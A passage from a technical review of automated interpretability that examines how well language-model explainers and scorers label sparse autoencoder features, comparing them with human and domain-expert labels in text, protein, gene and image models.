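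Their best evidence is a feature that responds to "so far". Delphi's label was simply the phrase "so far", and its detection score was 97.5%. The human label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and specified which word in each phrase activates the feature, but it scored only 59%. The scorer probably misapplied the human label. If it had applied the label correctly, it would have accepted every passage containing "so far", just as it would with Delphi's label. The extra phrases could have lowered the score only if many of the inactive passages contained "thus far" or "to date", which is unlikely in random text. A more careful label could also have gained little here, since Delphi's label was only 2.5 points short of a perfect score without the other phrases.

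The human label for feature 11 describes it as anticipating a next word related to applications, and scored 55%. Delphi's label describes the text in which the feature is active, and scored 85.5%. The human label is much harder to use than a topic label because the scorer has to read a passage and guess whether the subject model is predicting such a word next, and the label leaves out most of what the scorer needs. Parkhamchuk and Payne call automated labels for features of this kind wrong, and estimate that the kind makes up about 15% of features. That seems too harsh on Delphi's label, which predicts quite well when the feature is active, although it leaves out what the feature does.

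A third human label, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. An uninformative label should score about 50%, so the scorer was systematically wrong. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the label was accurate when they tested it by hand. The scorer may have misread the label, or the label may have been mistaken, and there is no answer key to check against.

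The rest of their data partly supports their view. The human labels nearly tie on the embedding score, which does not require a language model to apply the label as a rule. However, the embedding score may also be too crude to detect real mistakes, since a label can be on the right topic and still be wrong. Parkhamchuk and Payne also grouped the features by how much of their activation falls on a single token. For the five features where one token accounts for at least half, human labels average 70.0%, Delphi's 89.5% and the agent's 91.6%. These should be the easiest features to label, yet human labels fall furthest behind on them. Interpretability researchers are unlikely to have missed a pattern dominated by one token, so the wording of their labels is a more likely cause, though five features are too few to be sure.

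Parkhamchuk and Payne also take the low human scores as weak evidence that the scores have a ceiling, set by how cleanly the features behave. This is less convincing, because if the scorer mishandles careful human labels, their low scores aren't good evidence of how high a good label could score. The post also describes a simple script that tried several labelling strategies, kept the label with the highest score and did better than both Delphi and the agent, so there was evidently still some room for higher scores.

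People sometimes write short, simple labels. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* examines 722 features that people had labelled for another project. The labels average just under three words, and only 235 are distinct. For 70 features, the annotators added a note qualifying the label. Labels this short might suit an automated scorer much better than those in the SPAR study. How well people do in a comparison with language models therefore depends partly on their labelling instructions.

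Any fluent reader of English could name the features that Parkhamchuk and Payne describe without specialist knowledge. They involve phrases such as "so far", the names of months, television, and dates in event announcements. The study is good evidence that careful human labels can get low scores from an automated scorer, but almost no evidence about whether explainers know things that human reviewers do not.

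### Where the domain experts come in

No published comparison of human and model labels appears to have used labels written by domain experts, or features chosen because general reviewers found them hard. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly given people tasks other than writing labels to compare with a model's.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) comes closest to testing whether people or language models notice more. People and a language model did the same task on 56 features, picking out the passage that did not belong among a feature's activating examples. The task did not require knowing the right name for the feature. People picked correctly 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the examples came from the feature's strongest activations. Largely the same features were easy or hard for people and the model, with a rank correlation of 0.85,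 but people mostly did better. The paper concludes that language models do not seem to be finding convoluted patterns that people cannot see. This is reassuring about typical features, but a sample of 56 would contain few specialist ones unless someone had deliberately included them.

In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated the labelling and scoring process on 30 features of Gemma 2 2B, and GPT-5-mini's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time. The paper describes the annotators as having high-school-level English. They were suitable for checking everyday features, but their agreement with a model is weak evidence about specialist ones. Raw agreement, like plain accuracy, can be high simply because most test passages are inactive. The correlation between scores based on human and machine predictions was lower, at 0.74.

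In other studies, people judged or used labels that a model had written. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers rated an agent's labels for 40 features and agreed on whether a label was plausible in 92.5% of cases. But two people who don't know a field could easily agree that a wrong label is plausible. In *SAEExplainer*, three annotators used machine-written labels to tell an activating text from an inactive one, and with the best method's labels they were right for about 44 features out of 50. This shows that people can apply the labels, but it doesn't show that their own labels would have been worse.

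People still had a clear advantage at the reverse task, which is finding the feature that represents a given concept. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) gave AI agents 20 of these tasks, with concepts such as the Portuguese language. The agents scored 65.82 overall, while features from a baseline curated by experts scored 85.56. The agents were good at finding features that were active on the right text, but much worse at finding ones that changed the subject model's output in the right way. Their steering score was 31.47, compared with 57.75 for the expert baseline. Being good at finding features doesn't necessarily mean being good at labelling them, but this is evidence from September 2026 that agents had not overtaken experts at everything in this area.

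In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four hospital clinicians, each with at least ten years of experience, rated 30 machine-written labels for features of a model that predicts deaths from patient records. They saw the same information as the explainer that wrote the labels, and their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5. No label received the lowest rating, "completely wrong". However, the clinicians often disagreed about individual labels. They also didn't write any labels themselves, so the study cannot show whether theirs would have been better.

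Six of the labels received a rating of 2 or less from at least one clinician. Some of these labels named a specific cause, such as cardiogenic shock, in which the heart fails to pump enough blood. It took a clinician to recognise that the variables most closely tied to the feature could not distinguish this from other kinds of shock, and so did not justify the explainer's label.

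## Whether scoring can recognise a correct specialist label

Most of the comparisons in the last section depend on an automated scorer giving the better label the higher score. The low scores of careful human labels cast some doubt on whether it does. The doubt is greater for specialist features, because a scorer without the relevant knowledge cannot apply a correct label, and because random text contains few near misses that would expose a shallow one, as the "stop" example showed.

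### How a shallow label can win

Suppose a feature, much like A/1/1544, is active only on Base64 that encodes ASCII text. A researcher tests two labels on 100 active passages and 100 random inactive ones. By chance, two of the inactive passages contain other Base64, such as fragments of encoded images.

The label "Base64 strings" is easy to apply. The scorer accepts all 100 active passages and wrongly accepts only the two inactive passages that contain encoded images. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 99%, the average of 100% on active passages and 98% on inactive ones.

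The correct label is "Base64 that encodes ASCII text". A scorer that can recognise Base64 but cannot decode it has to guess which strings fit that label. If it accepts 60% of Base64 strings, whatever they encode, it will accept 60 of the 100 active passages and, on average, 1.2 of the two inactive passages that encode images. It will therefore reject 98.8 of the 100 inactive passages on average. This gives the correct label a balanced accuracy of about 79%, which is 20 points lower than the broader label "Base64" would get from the same scorer.

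The researcher could make the test harder by using only near misses as inactive passages, so that all 200 passages contain Base64. The label "Base64 strings" would then score 50%, because the scorer would accept every passage. The correct label would also score 50%, because the scorer would be guessing, accepting 60 of the 100 active passages and rejecting 40 of the 100 inactive ones.

| Label and scorer | Random inactive passages | Only near misses |
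|---|---|---|
| "Base64 strings" | 99% | 50% |
| Correct label, scorer cannot decode | 79% | 50% |
| Correct label, scorer can decode | 100% | 100% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Let q be the share of inactive passages that are near misses, and p the share of Base64 strings that the guessing scorer accepts. The shallow label scores 1 − q/2 and the correct one scores 1/2 + p(1 − q)/2, so the shallow label leads by

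(1 − p)(1 − q)/2

This quantity is never negative. If the scorer can only guess, the correct label may tie with the near misses but cannot score higher than them, however many the test contains.

A scorer with partial knowledge does not necessarily help. If it classifies 90% of Base64 strings correctly, the correct label scores about 95% on the random test, still below the competing label's 99%. The correct label scores higher only when more than one in nine inactive passages are near misses. Even with a perfect decoder, the correct label leads by only one point on the random test, which a researcher could easily mistake for noise.

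Scorers are often small, cheap models, since testing a label takes many more calls than writing one. When EleutherAI gave the same labels to scorers of different sizes, the scores differed. Scoring errors can also affect the labels themselves if researchers use the scores to train an explainer or choose among its attempts. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* argues that this selection pushes explainers towards generic labels that fit a whole family of features.

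### Tests with near misses

In 2024 EleutherAI replaced the random inactive passages in its detection test with passages that activated similar features. For each feature, the team used the ten strongest activating examples from the ten features with the closest directions. Balanced accuracy fell from above 80% to about chance, then rose again as the team moved to less similar features. EleutherAI concluded that the labels were not specific enough to separate similar contexts.

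The fall probably overstates how bad the labels were. Similar features are often active on the same passage, and the team did not remove the overlaps. Some of the supposedly inactive passages may therefore have activated the feature being tested, and even a perfect label would have lost points on them. As the Base64 example shows, a score near 50% can also occur either because the label is too broad or because the scorer is unable to apply a good one.

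*Descriptive Collision* proposes a version that avoids the overlaps, discrimination scoring. For each pair of similar features, a researcher collects texts on which only the first is active and texts on which only the second is active. The scorer then rates how well each text fits the first feature's label. The label's score is the share of comparisons in which the right text gets the higher rating. "Plural nouns" would score about 50% against another feature for plural nouns, even if it predicted its own feature's activity very well. The paper estimates that using eight similar features, with four pairs of texts for each, would take about 32 times as much compute as ordinary detection. It does not test the method on a scorer.

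Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, try to falsify each label using similar sentences instead of similar features. They collect sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. They argue that existing explainers tend to write labels that are too broad, and that these harder tests expose biases in existing methods. They also got better labels by splitting each one into components and revising it repeatedly.

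Another way to catch an overly broad label is to have a language model write new text from it, as *SAEExplainer* did for the Dart feature. A second feature in that paper responds to the HTML tags for superscript. An early version of the explainer labelled it "HTML tags and their attributes", and none of the text written from that label activated the feature. All the text written from the final label, which named the superscript tags, did.

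However, the result depends on what the writing model produces. If asked for Base64 strings, a model would probably encode a short English phrase, which would activate the feature and make the shallow label look perfect. During SAEExplainer's training, each label was scored by the single text that activated the feature most strongly, so a label could score well if just one text happened to activate the feature strongly.

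### High scores on wrong labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of how misleading a high score can be. They checked a random sample of 300 GPT-4 labels from OpenAI's study of GPT-2, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8, for two kinds of error.

One test was for labels that covered too much. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted a label and put each into a sentence. On average, the neuron was active for only 64% of these, which is the label's precision. A second test was for labels that covered too little. GPT-3.5 read text from a large corpus that had activated the neuron and judged that the label fitted 50% of it, which is the label's recall. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about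 Philadelphia.

Huang and colleagues explain how such labels could score so well. OpenAI had tested each label on ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the label "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong, but the test can reveal this only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance is

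1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

The faulty label would get a perfect score the other 99.5% of the time. Near misses for a specialist feature may well be rarer than the number 2001.

The low recall is partly a result of studying polysemantic neurons, which are often active on text that a label for one of their meanings does not cover. This does not explain the low precision, because a polysemantic neuron could still be active on all the text its label covers. Within the sample, labels with higher simulation scores did no better in the new test, with a correlation of −0.1. The narrow range of scores, all between 0.8 and 1, weakens this evidence.

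*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines which measures can distinguish a correct label from one that is too broad or too narrow. Its introductory example uses six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that is active only on the pets. Recall is perfect for both "pet" and the broader "animal", while precision is perfect for "pet" and the narrower "dog" and "cat". A third measure accounts for both kinds of error by dividing the number of images that fit the label and activate the neuron by the number that do either. It gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33.

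They then tested 18 measures by simulating labels that were too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score dropped. Only five measures passed both tests. Pearson correlation passed, but it failed when combined with OpenAI's way of choosing passages, which takes the strongest activations plus a random sample. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a scorer ranks an active passage above an inactive one, also failed.

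Tests of this kind hide errors because they contain a far higher share of active passages than ordinary text. In the Base64 example, 2% of random passages contain Base64 of the wrong kind. If 1% of ordinary passages contain Base64 that encodes text, only about a third of the passages that fit the label "Base64 strings" would activate the feature. In the test, 50% of passages are active, so the false alarms barely lower the score.

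### Untrained networks and unstable scores

A high average score does not show that the features reflect anything the subject model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random numbers in place of the learned parameters. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels. The fuzzing scores for the trained and random models were often similar. The gap was wider for the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that scores could distinguish trained one-layer models from random ones.

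The scores did have some meaning, since they dropped to nearly chance in a control experiment where Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise for each token. A random network given ordinary text still passes on information about which tokens it received, and an autoencoder can recover it. The random models' features were mostly active on one or a few tokens, while features in the trained models' later layers depended less on particular tokens.

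Labels that name a single token are easy to write and apply, and they may be correct, but a set of them can average as high a score as a set that includes technical concepts. If 1% of a dictionary's features were specialist, an explainer that labelled those features no better than chance would lose at most half a percentage point of average balanced accuracy. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar problem with the autoencoders themselves. Those with some parts left random scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

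Scores for individual features have a different problem from averages, which is that they are unstable. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. They treat anything below 0.5 as poor. When they drew a new random set of examples, the correlation for detection scores was 0.18 for one subject model and 0.07 for the other. For simulation scores it was slightly below zero. A single score for a specialist feature is therefore weak evidence, and a fair comparison of two labels requires scoring both on the same passages, over several draws.

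A label's wording affects its fuzzing score more than its detection score. When van der Ben and colleagues paraphrased labels without changing the examples, the scores before and after paraphrasing had correlations of 0.82 and 0.93 for detection, but only 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing. A difference in fuzzing score between a person's label and an explainer's may therefore reflect phrasing more than knowledge.

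Van der Ben and colleagues found that detection was the most stable of the four measures they tried. But they computed it as an AUC, using the strongest activations and random inactive passages, a combination Oikarinen, Yan and Weng advise against. They were also testing whether scores are consistent, not whether they are correct. A scorer that cannot decode Base64, for example, could consistently prefer the wrong label.

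### How reliable are human ratings?

Using people as scorers instead introduces different errors. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to mark which images contained a given concept. In a first test on five neurons for clear concepts such as "lizard", where the researchers already knew the right answers, the workers were wrong about 13% of the time.

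For rare concepts, that is enough to swamp the correct answers. Suppose that 10 images out of 1,000 show a lizard. Workers with a 13% error rate would correctly mark about nine of them and wrongly mark about 129 others. Agreement between workers helps less than one might expect. If 1% of images contain the concept and two workers independently say that an image does, the probability that they are right is

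(0.01 × 0.87²) / (0.01 × 0.87² + 0.99 × 0.13²) ≈ 31%

A third worker who agrees raises this to 75%. The researchers used this kind of calculation to combine ratings. In the full study, they improved it with an initial estimate from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text.

The calculation assumes that workers make their mistakes independently. This is probably untrue for specialist labels, because people who lack the same knowledge tend to make the same mistakes. Nine workers who cannot tell encoded text from encoded images are little better than one. The researchers acknowledge that they can correct for careless errors but cannot give workers domain knowledge, so crowd ratings may favour simple labels over more complex ones that require it. They suggest recruiting domain experts to judge labels in a specific field.

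This may have affected their main comparison, which covered five labelling methods and 200 neurons from two vision models. The best method, which picks one concept from a fixed list, had an average correlation of 0.19 with the neurons' activity. MAIA, the agent whose labels roughly matched those of human experts in its developers' own tests, averaged 0.12. The researchers attribute the weaker results of methods based on language models to inconsistent quality and to labels that describe only the strongest activations. Both explanations are plausible, but workers may also have found the more detailed labels harder to apply.

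People are more consistent when they do not have to apply a label. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* used an odd-one-out task with five passages, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. When two EleutherAI researchers tried the same 40 features, their success rates correlated at 0.87, although each feature came up only three to five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rates correlated with theirs at 0.86 and 0.69.

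Weaker automated judges were less reliable. Llama 3.1 8B picked the right passage only 27% of the time, and its results had a correlation of 0.64 with the human results across all 56 features. A method that used a small embedding model to compare the meanings of passages had a correlation of 0.48.

The odd passage in this test activates a different feature, but it may look nothing like the others. Someone who doesn't know what Base64 is could still pick out an English paragraph from among four Base64 strings. The test can therefore show that a specialist feature has a coherent pattern even when no one taking it can name the pattern. It could also help researchers decide which features need a specialist. If people easily find the odd passage but the feature's label scores badly, the problem is probably with the label or the scorer rather than the feature. Testing whether people can see finer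 distinctions would require an odd passage that nearly fits the pattern, such as an encoded image among encoded texts.

### Tests with planted answers

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by inventing the pattern themselves, so that they know the correct label in advance. OpenAI used such "neuron puzzles" in its 2023 study. The human baseline came from one person, Rajan Troll, so it cannot show how much people differ or how a chemist would compare with a programmer.

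*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a much larger test, with more than 2,000 functions that imitate parts of a neural network. About 1,000 work on numbers and 1,000 on strings of characters. The rest respond to topics such as winter sports, or connect facts such as countries and their capitals. The system being tested is not shown how a function works, so it chooses inputs, observes the outputs, and then describes the function in words, and also in code for the numerical and string functions.

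Some functions contain exceptions that are easy to miss. One returns the capital of any country except those in South America, for which it returns "undefined". A system that tries only Japan, France and Kenya would write a description that is wrong for South America. Schwettmann and colleagues found that language models tended to describe the overall pattern correctly but miss such local details. Their best agent, which designed its own experiments, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. That figure is from 2023 and is a poor guide to what current models can do.

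FIND contains little specialist material. Its numerical functions require some mathematics, but its string functions do things like reverse a word or change its last letter to the next one in the alphabet. Most educated readers could name topics such as plants and botany, or the link between gemstones and their colours. Noticing the pattern and its exceptions is harder than naming it.

FIND's design also limits which specialist patterns it could include. A language model, Vicuna-13B, runs the topic and fact functions by judging whether an input fits. It gave an average score of 0.85 to inputs that people had chosen as good examples of a topic, and 0.08 to inputs chosen for other topics. It could not reliably run a function for a concept it cannot recognise. MAIA's artificial neurons had the same limitation. FIND's string functions are ordinary programs, so they do not depend on a language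 model. A short program could decode Base64, respond only when the result is text, and produce as many near misses as a researcher wanted.

Later benchmarks have mostly tested something other than whether labels are right. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses artificial autoencoders with known answers to check the measures in SAEBench, a widely used set of tests of autoencoder quality. Two of these measures, which concern how well features isolate particular concepts, failed several checks. SAEScientist-Bench tests the reverse of labelling.

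No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to plant specialist patterns and have both explainers and people label them. Building one would not be especially hard for encodings or programming languages, where a program can decide whether each input fits the pattern. In chemistry or medicine, an expert would have to invent realistic patterns. But experts in those fields have already recorded what many proteins, molecules and medical images contain, so researchers can check labels against those records instead.

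## Labels in biology, chemistry and medicine, checked against expert annotation

Researchers also train neural networks on proteins, genes, molecules and medical images. The features of these models are a demanding test for an explainer because few general reviewers can read the material. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string with one letter per amino acid. A biochemist may spot the part of the string that corresponds to a metal-binding site, but most people would not. Labels for protein features can be checked against Swiss-Prot, the part of the UniProt database that human curators have reviewed, which records where the binding sites and other working parts of many proteins are. *Weird features in protein LLMs* also argues for looking at biology because researchers will tune interpretability methods on language until only rare failures remain, and biology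 may differ enough to expose them.

Language models have written many labels that agree with expert annotations. In the protein studies, however, the model could read those annotations while writing the labels, so it may have summarised what experts already knew.

### Matching features with a protein database

A database can supply labels without any explainer. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on all six layers of a small version of ESM-2, a language model for protein sequences, with about 10,000 features per layer. They compared the positions where each feature was active with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, such as zinc fingers and signal peptides. Their measure was F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Precision here is the share of the feature's active positions that belong to the concept, and recall is the share of the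 concept that the feature finds. (Huang and colleagues, in their check of GPT-4's labels, took the label's point of view, so what they call precision corresponds to recall here.)

Simon and Zou adjusted recall to count an annotated region as found if the feature was active anywhere in it. One feature, for example, is active on just two positions in tyrosine recombinases, a group of enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. Its precision is perfect, but Swiss-Prot marks the enzyme's whole working region, which is hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall was only 0.011 and its F1 about 0.02. The adjustment raised both recall and F1 to 1. This is reasonable, but it means that a label can be incomplete even when the match is perfect. The label "tyrosine recombinase" identifies the proteins that activate the feature but not the two positions, which an explainer could usefully add.

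By this measure, up to 2,548 features in a layer matched some concept with an F1 above 0.5, compared with at most 46 neurons. When Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's learned parameters, no features matched a biological concept, although hundreds still tracked single amino acids. Comparison with expert annotations therefore distinguished the trained model from the shuffled one, which the automated scores in the study by Heap and colleagues often failed to do.

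But labels taken from a database are limited to the names it contains. Simon and Zou describe three neighbouring features that all matched the same concept, the barrel-shaped part of TonB-dependent receptors, which bacteria use to take in nutrients. The first, with an F1 of 0.998, is specific to these receptors. The other two, with F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611, respond to barrel-shaped proteins more generally, so the database's best label for them is too narrow. A model may have made the same mistake with the Latin plant names.

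### Did the explainer read the proteins or the annotations?

Simon and Zou also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet label 1,200 features. One of these, f/939, is active on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a motif of 23 amino acids in a family of enzymes that break down nucleotide compounds. Biologists write the motif as GX₅EX₇REUXEEXGU, where X can be any amino acid and U is a water-repelling one such as leucine. To discover the motif from sequences alone, a reader would have to notice a few fixed letters at fixed distances in proteins that otherwise differ.

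The researchers collected proteins that activated the feature to different degrees, including some that didn't activate it at all. They gave Claude a table with each protein's sequence, its highest activation, the positions and letters of the active amino acids, and much of its Swiss-Prot entry, including its name, family, function and annotated motifs. Claude labeled the feature as responding to the Nudix box, particularly the amino acids that bind metal ions. To test the label, the researchers gave Claude the database entries of new proteins, without activations, and had it use the label to predict the highest activation in each. The correlation between predicted and true values was 0.98 for this feature, and the median correlation over all 1,200 features was 0.72.

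The label is correct, but Claude hardly needed to recognise the motif, because the answer was already in the table. All but one of the proteins that strongly activate the feature have a Swiss-Prot annotation called "Nudix box". The test had the same weakness, since Claude could look for the same words in the new entries. Claude also had to give only one number per protein, so a label could score well even if it named the wrong position.

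Simon and Zou found almost no relation between how well a feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept and how well its label predicted activations (a correlation of 0.11). They take this as a sign that language models can describe features that the database does not classify. This is true in practice, but Claude had also read free text about function and family, which the 433 concepts leave out. Feature f/8386 is a more interesting case. It responds to a coil built from repeating units of six amino acids, which Swiss-Prot does not annotate and which occurs in proteins with quite different functions. Claude's label identified the coil, though it predicted activations less accurately than the label for f/939 did. Claude may have recognized the structure itself, or the names and families in the table may have mentioned the repeats.

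Banerjee, Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models*, had GPT-4.1-nano label individual neurons of ESM-2 in much the same way. They gave it UniProt descriptions and properties computed from each sequence, and the resulting labels closely follow those inputs. For example, it labelled one neuron as responding to secreted proteins with low or negative scores on GRAVY, a standard measure of how strongly a protein repels water. A biologist might have seen a simpler pattern behind that combination, but the researchers did not ask one. The scorer, a smaller model trained for the task, received the same descriptions and properties as GPT-4.1-nano.

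In a second check that did not depend on reading annotations, Banerjee and colleagues strengthened neurons whose labels mentioned a high or low value of some property while ESM-2 generated new proteins. The proteins' weight, GRAVY score and predicted instability moved apart in the expected directions, whereas strengthening randomly chosen neurons had no such effect. Steering with more specific labels worked less well. Of 100 proteins generated with neurons labelled "zinc finger", only one contained a fully correct zinc finger, although several others came close.

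Researchers could test what an explainer contributes by running it on sequences and active positions alone, on annotations alone, and on both. If the annotations alone produced equally good labels, the explainer would be summarising Swiss-Prot well. That is still useful when there are thousands of features, but it would be weak evidence that the explainer can interpret proteins better than a biochemist.

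### Turning labels into predictions

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, checked labels more strictly. They studied Boltz-1, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 short stretches of sequence around the active positions, with the protein's name and up to six nearby annotations, and it wrote a one-sentence label for each feature. They then split each label into two claims, one about which amino acid activates the feature and one about the context, such as binding zinc or lying at the end of a helix.

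They tested the context claims by enrichment, which is how much more often the context occurs where the feature is active than it does elsewhere. The choice of "elsewhere" matters a great deal. One label says that a feature responds to the histidine in the HRD motif (histidine, arginine, aspartate), a signature of kinases, the enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins. The published figures imply that the feature was active on 17 histidines, nine of them in an HRD motif. The whole collection had about 4,940 histidines, 23 of them in an HRD motif. The enrichment is therefore

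(9/17) / (23/4,940) ≈ 114

Comparing with all 196,175 amino acids in the collection would have given about 4,500, but most of that would only reflect the feature's preference for histidine.

All 17 labels tested this way were right about the amino acid, as expected, since Claude could see it highlighted. The researchers could test 16 of the context claims, and 11 passed. The table shows examples of each kind, with shortened labels.

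| Label | Enrichment for the context (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Histidine in the HRD motif | 114 (68–178) | holds |
| Lysine or arginine at a binding or active site | 20.3 (12.8–29.6) | holds |
| Histidine or cysteine that holds zinc | 13.0 (9.2–18.1) | holds |
| Glutamate at the start of a helix | 1.95 (0.70–3.47) | fails, on very few examples |
| Proline at structural boundaries | 0.94 (0.92–0.95) | fails |
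| Leucine or isoleucine at the end of a helix | 0.77 (0.51–1.06) | fails |

Claude's label for the proline feature fails because it adds an expert-sounding context that the data do not support. The feature is active on 86.5% of all the prolines in the collection, so it is close to being simply a proline detector. A general reviewer who knew only that P stands for proline would have produced a better label by writing "the letter P".

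The HRD label is the best evidence that an explainer contributed some knowledge of its own. The annotation beside the histidine marked the neighbouring aspartate as part of the active site, but it did not describe the motif that the label names. Claude presumably combined the annotation with the letters in the sequence and what it knew about kinases. The label is only partly right, because the feature missed 14 of the 23 HRD motifs, and eight of the 17 histidines on which it was active were outside those motifs. Strong enrichment shows that a label captures something real, but the feature may respond to a narrower or somewhat different pattern.

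Jedryszek and Crook repeated their checks after removing every protein that Claude had seen while writing the labels, and no verdict changed. The successful labels therefore describe patterns that also hold for proteins Claude had not seen while writing them. The repeated checks cannot show whether Claude found those patterns in the sequences or in the annotations.

A separate experiment suggests that Claude paid little attention to context. Asked to pick the odd one out of five stretches of protein, it was right 34.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A simple rule that compared only the highlighted letters was right 36.3% of the time. In the 150 trials where the odd stretch had the same main amino acid as the others, Claude's accuracy fell to 15.3%, no better than guessing. The result shows that Claude's successes in this test came mostly from matching letters. It does not show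 that Claude is unable to read context, because many of the 93 features in those trials may have had no clear pattern to find, and the prompt told Claude to consider the letters first.

In the same study, a tight limit on the length of Claude's replies could have led to the opposite error, concluding that meaningful features made no sense. When Jedryszek and Crook allowed only 16 tokens, Claude scored 17% on features for single amino acids, which are the easiest features of this kind. With 512 tokens to reason in, it scored 97%.

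### Genes and molecules

Models of gene activity are even harder to interpret. Their input is a single cell, described by how active each of several thousand genes is, so there is no sequence to look at. Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, made these models' features easier to interpret by listing the genes that matter most to each one. For each of the ten cells that most strongly activated a feature, they found the three most similar cells that didn't activate it. They then replaced the active cell's gene values with those of an inactive cell, one gene at a time, and measured how far the feature's activation fell.

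An immunologist read these gene lists without knowing which came from autoencoder features and which from individual neurons. The expert's labels included "cytotoxic lymphocyte", a kind of immune cell that kills other cells, and a process in which cells release chemical signals that attract other cells. The researchers also used a standard algorithm that looks up which known biological processes involve the genes at the top of each list. For nearly half of the autoencoder features, neither the expert nor the algorithm found a label. The study did not test a language model, but its design would suit a direct comparison. A language model could receive the same gene lists as the immunologist, and both could then predict which new cells would activate each feature.

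*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) matched features from Geneformer, another model of gene activity, against five biological databases. Of 82,525 working features, 52.4% had a statistically significant link to at least one database entry. This standard is easier to meet than Simon and Zou's F1 threshold, because it only requires a feature's genes to overlap with a known process more than chance would predict. That process may describe only a small part of what the feature does.

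*Genome-Factory* (2025) uses regression to link features in models that read DNA to outside measurements. For example, the method can find that a feature's activation rises with the presence of a known motif. The paper calls this an initial step and does not present it as a validated tool for discovery. The next section covers features that text models use for DNA sequences.

Labels in chemistry are even easier to check. Many models read molecules as SMILES strings, which spell out atoms and bonds in ordinary characters. Acetic acid, for example, is CC(=O)O. Suppose a feature responds to carboxylic acids, the group that includes acetic acid. A reviewer who knew no chemistry might label it "the characters C(=O)O". That label would wrongly include methyl acetate, CC(=O)OC, which is an ester and not an acid, and would miss acetic acid when it is written as OC(C)=O. Standard chemistry software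 can tell which group a molecule belongs to however the string is written, so researchers could test both "carboxylic acids" and the character-based label on thousands of molecules without asking a chemist about each one.

### Pathology slides, faces and satellite images

*Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, is the most careful comparison of labelling methods for images. It used computer-generated faces, slides of tissue from head and neck cancers, and satellite images of Europe. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 images that activated a feature, usually alongside images that did not, and it wrote a label. It then used the label to sort up to 100 active and 100 inactive new images. The scores below are F1 in percent, and guessing would give about 50.

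| Inactive images shown to the explainer | Faces | Tissue slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Real images with the most similar features | 58.6 | 64.1 | 61.7 |
| Synthetic copies with the concept reduced | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

No method was best on all three image sets. Synthetic copies helped with faces, where an image generator can remove a hat and leave the rest mostly unchanged. They made results worse for tissue slides, where many features concern the whole image and it is unclear what a slide without "dense cellular architecture" should look like. Real images chosen for their similarity did badly on all three sets. Meissen and colleagues suggest this is because real pairs that differ in only one respect are rare. The design of the test may also have contributed, since few of its inactive images were likely to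 closely resemble active ones.

The strongest activations were also poor examples for real images. One tissue feature concerned hypochromasia (pale staining). Its strongest activations may come from empty slides, which are pale, but a pathologist would not use them to illustrate the term. For tissue slides, examples from the top 60% of activations gave a score of 69.9, while the most extreme ones gave 63.6.

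None of these scores involved a pathologist. GPT-4.1 both wrote the labels and applied them, so if it misunderstood a medical term, it could make the same mistake twice and still score well. The labels "high nuclear density" and "hyaline cartilage matrix" sound plausible and scored 0.95 and 0.75, but those scores don't show whether a specialist would agree with them. Hospital clinicians did rate the patient-record labels discussed earlier, and they found that some named too specific a cause.

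Meissen and colleagues explain how a wrong label can score well even if the scorer applies it perfectly. Suppose that a feature tracks some true concept with an F1 of φ, and that the label names a different concept which overlaps with the true one. Let c be the share of images with either concept that also have the other. If the feature's errors are unrelated to the places where the two concepts differ, precision and recall are both c × φ, and so

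F1 = c × φ

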